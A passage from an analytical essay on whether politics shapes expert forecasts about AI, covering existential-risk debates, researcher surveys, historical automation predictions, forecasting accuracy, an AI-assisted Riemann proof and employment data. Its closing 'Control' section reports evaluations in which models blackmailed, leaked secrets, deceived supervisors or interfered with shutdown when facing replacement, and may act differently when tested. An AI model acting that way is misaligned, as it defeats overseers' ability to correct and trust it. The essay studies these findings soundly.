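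|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
| Facts | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| Values | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to improve alongside it, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence would require software to stay free of errors forever, with no second chance after a failure. Koçak and colleagues find that the whole debate on existential risk centers on whether AI is a design its makers can anticipate or a process that goes beyond what they can foresee. These two positions are close to Field's tool and agent views.

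Values may play a small part in this disagreement because nearly everyone thinks extinction would be terrible. People mainly disagree about whether it will happen, a question that only forecasts and causal claims can help answer. In the podcast's debate about AI companions, where people disagree about what a good relationship is, about a third of the conflicts were over values, although there were too few arguments to rule out chance.

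The method also relies heavily on the models, which had to supply at least one unstated premise for three-quarters of the conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the later comparison between speakers. As for the dispute over long arguments, pessimistic conclusions rested on only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.9 compared with 5.5.

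A premise about causes can still reflect ideology. For example, Republican economists expect tax cuts to raise growth more than Democratic economists do. Sowell's visions are hunches about causes, so a disagreement between them should appear in the table's row for causes. One of LeCun's premises is that AI breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting advantage. Someone who trusts competition will find that easier to believe than someone who expects capital to concentrate. We can't infer LeCun's politics from this premise, since he may have based it on how fast he has seen AI research spread.

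The debate about jobs contains clearer cases. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed on the podcast that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the gains will concentrate and whether displaced workers will recover without state help. Marxists and market liberals have argued about both questions for well over a century.

Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers believe their premises, but they suggest that research can narrow disagreements about causes, whereas disagreements about values need negotiation. The 22 forecasters are a discouraging precedent, because they disagreed mostly about causes and timing and yet barely changed their views in eight weeks. To test whether ideology influences such views, researchers could ask the same people causal questions unrelated to AI, such as whether regulation usually achieves its aims, and see whether the answers predict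 their views on AI.

### What a question about worry measures

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey from University College London, seems to suggest that few researchers take the danger seriously. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analyzed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Only 3 percent of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

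The 3 percent is low partly because the researchers put similar answers in separate categories, one for alignment and control (4 percent) and one for disempowerment (1 percent). Up to 8 percent therefore named something close to the loss of control that Field asked about. Even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 11 percent, and jobs accounted for 7 percent.

The question also asks for one worry rather than a probability. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may worry most about fake news because it is happening now. Field reports that in a survey by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40 percent of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. Both results can be true of the same people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) likewise found that its 10,800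 participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, even though some had just read headlines about catastrophe.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as prophets and hides how unsure they are. They have a point, because such numbers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Karger describes a survey in which members of the public gave AI a 2 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. After seeing the known probabilities of some very unlikely events, the same people gave a median of one in 30 million. Some just chose the lowest number on the list. Nobody had yet tried this on superforecasters or experts, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent comes from how people use small numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and put the risk at about 15 percent,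 whereas many of the institute's skeptics thought their own forecasts of around 0.1 percent were worryingly high.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, shows how two people with the same information can give different probabilities. Imagine a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Someone who asks how confident we can be of rolling a star may answer one in six, since only one star is certain. Someone who asks how likely a star could be may answer four in six, since all three unseen sides might have stars. Experts who know the same facts about AI could disagree in this way if skeptics count only demonstrated dangers and concerned experts also count those that nobody has ruled out.

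Researchers' expectations of the technology do predict their worries. About half of the London survey's respondents thought AGI was inevitable. Among those who did, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. Those who didn't were five times as likely to worry about hype. Again, we can't tell whether expecting AGI makes people fear it or whether both come from the people around them.

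### The missing test

No published study appears to compare AI experts' politics with their estimates of AI takeover. The closest is *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), which analyzes answers from 2,199 AI scientists in the United States. They rated themselves from liberal to conservative on two five-point scales, one for social issues and one for economic issues. They also rated how likely AI was to have various effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain).

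More conservative scientists expected slightly less harm and slightly more benefit. A scientist one point more conservative on both political scales rated the risks about 0.2 points lower and the benefits about 0.2 points higher, after adjusting for age, gender, research field, news habits and views about science. Believing that science is the best source of knowledge predicted expected benefits more strongly than either political scale did.

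The risks and benefits Bao asked about may explain part of the link. The risks were worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and lost jobs, and the benefits included national security and fighting terrorism. A liberal may think more about the risks and a conservative more about the benefits, even if they agree about what AI can do. Nothing on either list concerned machines taking control. Bao collected the answers before ChatGPT appeared. At about that time, Republicans in the general public were more worried about AI than Democrats, the reverse of the pattern among these scientists, so inferring experts' forecasts from polls of voters would be risky.

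If politics is as weakly related to takeover estimates as it was to these ratings, small surveys will miss the relationship. Researchers need about 800 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, far more than Field's 111 or the institute's 22. The London survey had more than enough people, so adding one question about politics and another about the probability of a takeover by a given date would have made the test possible.

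## Whose expectations have events borne out?

Some forecasts about thinking machines are old enough to check. In the 1950s and 1960s, Soviet philosophers argued about whether a machine could think, and Americans argued about whether machines would end paid work.

### Soviet Marxists and the thinking machine

In January 1950, Time magazine put an early American computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover and asked "Can Man Build a Superman?" Soviet journalists had a quota of anti-American propaganda to fill, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). That May, the science editor of the Literary Gazette responded with a scornful article. The attacks soon widened to cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control and feedback. In 1953, a writer under the name "Materialist" wrote in a leading philosophy journal that capitalists dreamed of factories run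 by a giant mechanical brain, with no workers left to strike.

The Soviet state wanted computers all the same. The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* describes Ekaterina Shkabara and Lev Dashevskii building the country's first computer while the newspapers made their work almost unmentionable. The government told scientists both to "criticize and destroy" Western science and to "overtake and surpass" it. The historian Slava Gerovitch, in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, finds that some scientists coped by putting their theories into political language, while others insisted that the content of science had nothing to do with ideology.

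Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* recounts how, after Stalin's death in 1953, the official Soviet view of cybernetics changed from "reactionary pseudoscience" to "science in the service of communism" by the early 1960s. Marx's writings had not changed, but different people held power and scientists could speak more freely. Knowing that a Soviet official was a Marxist was therefore not enough to predict which view he would defend.

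Soviet philosophers disagreed about thinking machines once they could discuss them openly. In a 1961 lecture, "Automata and Life", the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov argued that nothing in dialectical materialism, the official philosophy, ruled out building a complete living being from digital parts. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, also a materialist, disagreed with Kolmogorov's side. He held that people think by acting in a society, with tools and words that earlier generations made, so an engineer who copied a brain would have copied only one of the things that thinking requires.

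Events have favored Kolmogorov on what machines can do. Ilyenkov's view is harder to judge because he was talking about thought, not performance. Language models have never lived in a society, but they have learned from what people in many societies wrote down. A follower of Ilyenkov could say either that this explains why they perform so well or that they only borrow other people's thinking. No test of performance would show which answer is right.

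### The American automation scare

In March 1964, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the socialist writer Michael Harrington sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labor. Since most people got their income from jobs, the group asked the government to guarantee everyone an income.

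Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. But he didn't expect mass unemployment, and in 1966 he wrote that the world's economic problems for the next generation would come from scarcity, not from too much abundance.

Congress had meanwhile set up a commission on automation, whose members included the union leader Walter Reuther, IBM's Thomas Watson Jr. and the economist Robert Solow. They concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". They blamed recent unemployment on weak demand, which the government could correct, and expected productivity to grow only somewhat faster than before. They still recommended public jobs and a minimum family income for people the economy left behind.

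| Forecast | What machines would do | What would happen to work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Triple Revolution", 1964 | Produce almost without limit | The economy would need ever less of it | Wrong on both within 20 years |
| Simon, 1965 | Any human work by 1985 | Enough would remain | Wrong about machines, right about work |
| Automation commission, 1966 | Raise productivity somewhat faster | Jobs would go, but work would remain | Too hopeful about productivity after 1973, right about work |

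American employment rose from about 69 million in 1964 to 107 million in 1985. Unemployment fell from 5.2 percent to 3.5 percent by 1969, as the commission's explanation implied, though spending on the Vietnam War helped. These figures make the optimists look slightly more accurate than they were. In 1964 about 3 percent of men aged 25 to 54 were neither working nor looking for work, compared with about 10 percent today, and economists disagree about how much of the increase automation caused.

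The memorandum's central inference was never tested. Its signers argued that if machines could produce almost everything without people, jobs would stop providing most people with an income. But the machines of 1985 couldn't clean a hotel room or draft a contract, and productivity growth had slowed. Two decades of rising employment show that partial automation can leave plenty of work for people, but they are weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly everything.

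Ideology may have influenced the memorandum, since a forecast of vanishing jobs was a strong argument for the guaranteed income its signers wanted. But Reuther, a union leader, signed the commission's report, and Simon made a larger error about machines without sharing the signers' fears about jobs. He extrapolated from a program he had helped write that proved theorems in logic. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. A forecaster who learned from these errors to expect slow progress would have been accurate for half a century, but very inaccurate after that.

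### Forecasts of what AI could do

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about the future, 38 of which now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that the two groups assigned to the AI results that later occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
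|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same burst of progress in language models produced all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one bad miss than as four. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

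The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air. The superforecasters came closer on both questions because they expected less progress, the same caution that made their AI forecasts less accurate.

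Caution is also a good general rule. Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters in such a tournament have to identify the few subjects where the rule fails, and most participants didn't see that AI was one of them.

We also can't use the scores to decide whom to believe about catastrophe, because participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

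Many later forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd chose the forecasts himself, and many concern benchmarks, which AI can master without being able to do a person's job. But he includes his own errors, such as his prediction that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September.

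Todd gives a non-political explanation for his error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. In terms of the updating rule, he gave the older history about half the weight when he should have given it much less.

A few forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, an event the scenario places two years after its start would take two years and eight months. *AI 2027* was among the most aggressive published forecasts, but it missed by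 less than most of the cautious ones.

Predictions that the companies would fail have also done badly. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* reviews the record of a prominent critic of the industry, who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22 percent in 2025 and was up 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Most of that revenue comes from advertising, though, so its growth is little evidence of what AI can do.

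### Discovery and understanding

Several left-wing magazines have published versions of the claim that language models can't reason or find anything new, which is now among the easiest claims to check against events. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of further results. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof by working with the company's model Claude.

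The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the argument. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

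The model helped find a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for over 160 years. Skeptics can still say that it only recombined things people had written, and they may be right, but if so, we can no longer conclude that a system can't make such discoveries because it only recombines existing work.

Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about AI, makes a better objection in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but points out that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. If so, the proof is an impressive example of augmentation but doesn't show that AI can replace mathematicians. It also involved only one mathematician, so it doesn't show how many the field will need.

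The results don't settle whether a model understands what it proves. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that the AI proofs haven't. They describe a real loss. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that when OpenAI released its October results, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture, and found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI's help.

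A proof that baffles people can still be correct, and whether it enlightens them is a separate question from whether the machine understood it. Machine proofs neither strengthen nor weaken Emily Bender's argument about meaning or the Vatican's account of intelligence, but anyone who inferred from either that machines would never do original mathematics was wrong. Aaronson (2026) made this point in a title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then had to explain that he was joking because people on social media accused him of belittling the models.

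Hardly anyone expected the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) adds that the announcement surprised many people besides critics like Marcus.

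If specialists who build these systems were off by 28 years, we don't need ideology to explain why literary magazines were wrong too. The researchers can revise the date they gave, but a writer who says that machines can't discover anything *in principle* has to either give up the principle or stop drawing forecasts from it.

### Work so far

People who expected little to change by now have been much more accurate about jobs than about capability. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and it hasn't. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, employment rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

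Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations. The 16 percent figure that accompanies Garrison Lovely's Jacobin article comes from an earlier version of the study, which adjusted for changes at each firm. Without that adjustment, the gap has widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent.

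The gap appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to assist with tasks, employment is flat or rising. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, but the cause is still disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while other critics pointed to remote work and to technology companies that had hired too many people.

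Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which rates can't easily explain. They also concede that some of the gap predates ChatGPT and that it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research cites other researchers who found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

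These data bear on a disagreement within the left. A month before Lovely's article, Nuno Teles argued in Jacobin that AI threatens wages more than jobs. So far the payroll data show an adjustment in employment but not in base pay, which favors Lovely. But base pay excludes bonuses, and the Apollo economists found that wages grew more slowly in exposed occupations, which favors Teles, so the evidence doesn't rule out either forecast.

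Writers on opposite sides of politics have also reached the same conclusion about jobs. In September 2026, Bolt (2026) argued in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, on the conservative site Townhall, that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs, citing Geoffrey Hinton's withdrawn forecast about radiologists. A day later, Potts (2026) argued much the same in *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, in The New Republic, citing research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Bolt was criticizing people who fear AI, and Potts an industry that oversells it. Hawley and Lovely, who expect large job losses, are just as far apart politically. On this question, a writer's politics seems to be a better guide to whom they blame than to what they forecast.

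Replacement should show up first in programming, since AI is very good at it. SIEPR notes that in the same payroll data, employment of early-career software developers has fallen notably since ChatGPT appeared, while employment of older developers has held roughly steady or grown.

Narayanan's estimate that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job suggests one explanation. If beginners mostly write code, while experienced engineers mostly decide what to build and answer for the result, AI would take over the beginners' work sooner. That would support the expectation that the slow parts of a job will hold back the fast ones. But the slow parts may not stay slow, since AI companies are working on those too.

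Several of the boldest forecasts aren't due yet. Lovely recalls that Dario Amodei predicted in mid-2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman's deadline for automating most office tasks falls in 2027. The small effects in the 2026 employment figures are consistent with both a slow transition and the beginning of a fast one. Narayanan expects small effects now because factories took decades to adapt to electricity. Effects also start small in Song's Marxist model, where firms hand over little work until AI costs less than people, and most of the replacement follows quickly afterward.

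### Control

Published tests show AI models sometimes pursuing goals that nobody wanted them to have. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies tasks in a simulated office, where they learned that someone planned to replace them. Some models from every company tried blackmail or leaked secrets in at least some versions of the test. Other evaluators have seen models deceive their supervisors or interfere with their own shutdown.

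These results count against the simplest version of the tool view, in which a system has no aims beyond the ones its user gives it. We can't infer from them how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use, because the evaluators designed the situations to provoke it, and small changes in wording often made a large difference. Some models may also have detected that they were being tested. This possibility makes good behavior hard to interpret too, because a model may behave better when it detects a test.

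For a forecast of takeover to come true, a model would have to misbehave and be able to get around the people trying to stop it, and those people would have to fail to correct the problem in time. A blackmail attempt in a simulated office is evidence of misbehavior, but it doesn't show whether the other two conditions would be met.

The absence of a takeover so far is also weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, like the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration, and assigned 1 of those 20 percentage points to the years before 2027. Once those years pass without a catastrophe, her estimate should fall to 19/99, or 19.2 percent. The concerned participants and the skeptics both expected no catastrophe through 2026, so its absence barely changes the gap between them.

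Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof should change it. He says that people had named this problem for three decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that the proof's methods should work on anything one can test, including building better AI. He compares the announcement to a company revealing a huge stock of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet weapons-grade but shows that the process works. Naming a sign beforehand does protect forecasters from the suspicion that they picked it afterward. But the proof is a sign of ability rather than autonomy, and by Marcus's account a person directed the work throughout.

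How far a skeptic should move therefore depends on why the original estimate was low. Someone who thought AI would take many decades to become this capable should now raise that estimate. But many of the skeptics in the collaboration already expected AI to surpass people at most intellectual work by 2100, and thought people would stay in charge anyway. The proof gives them reason to expect such AI sooner, but it is hardly evidence about whether people could keep control of it.
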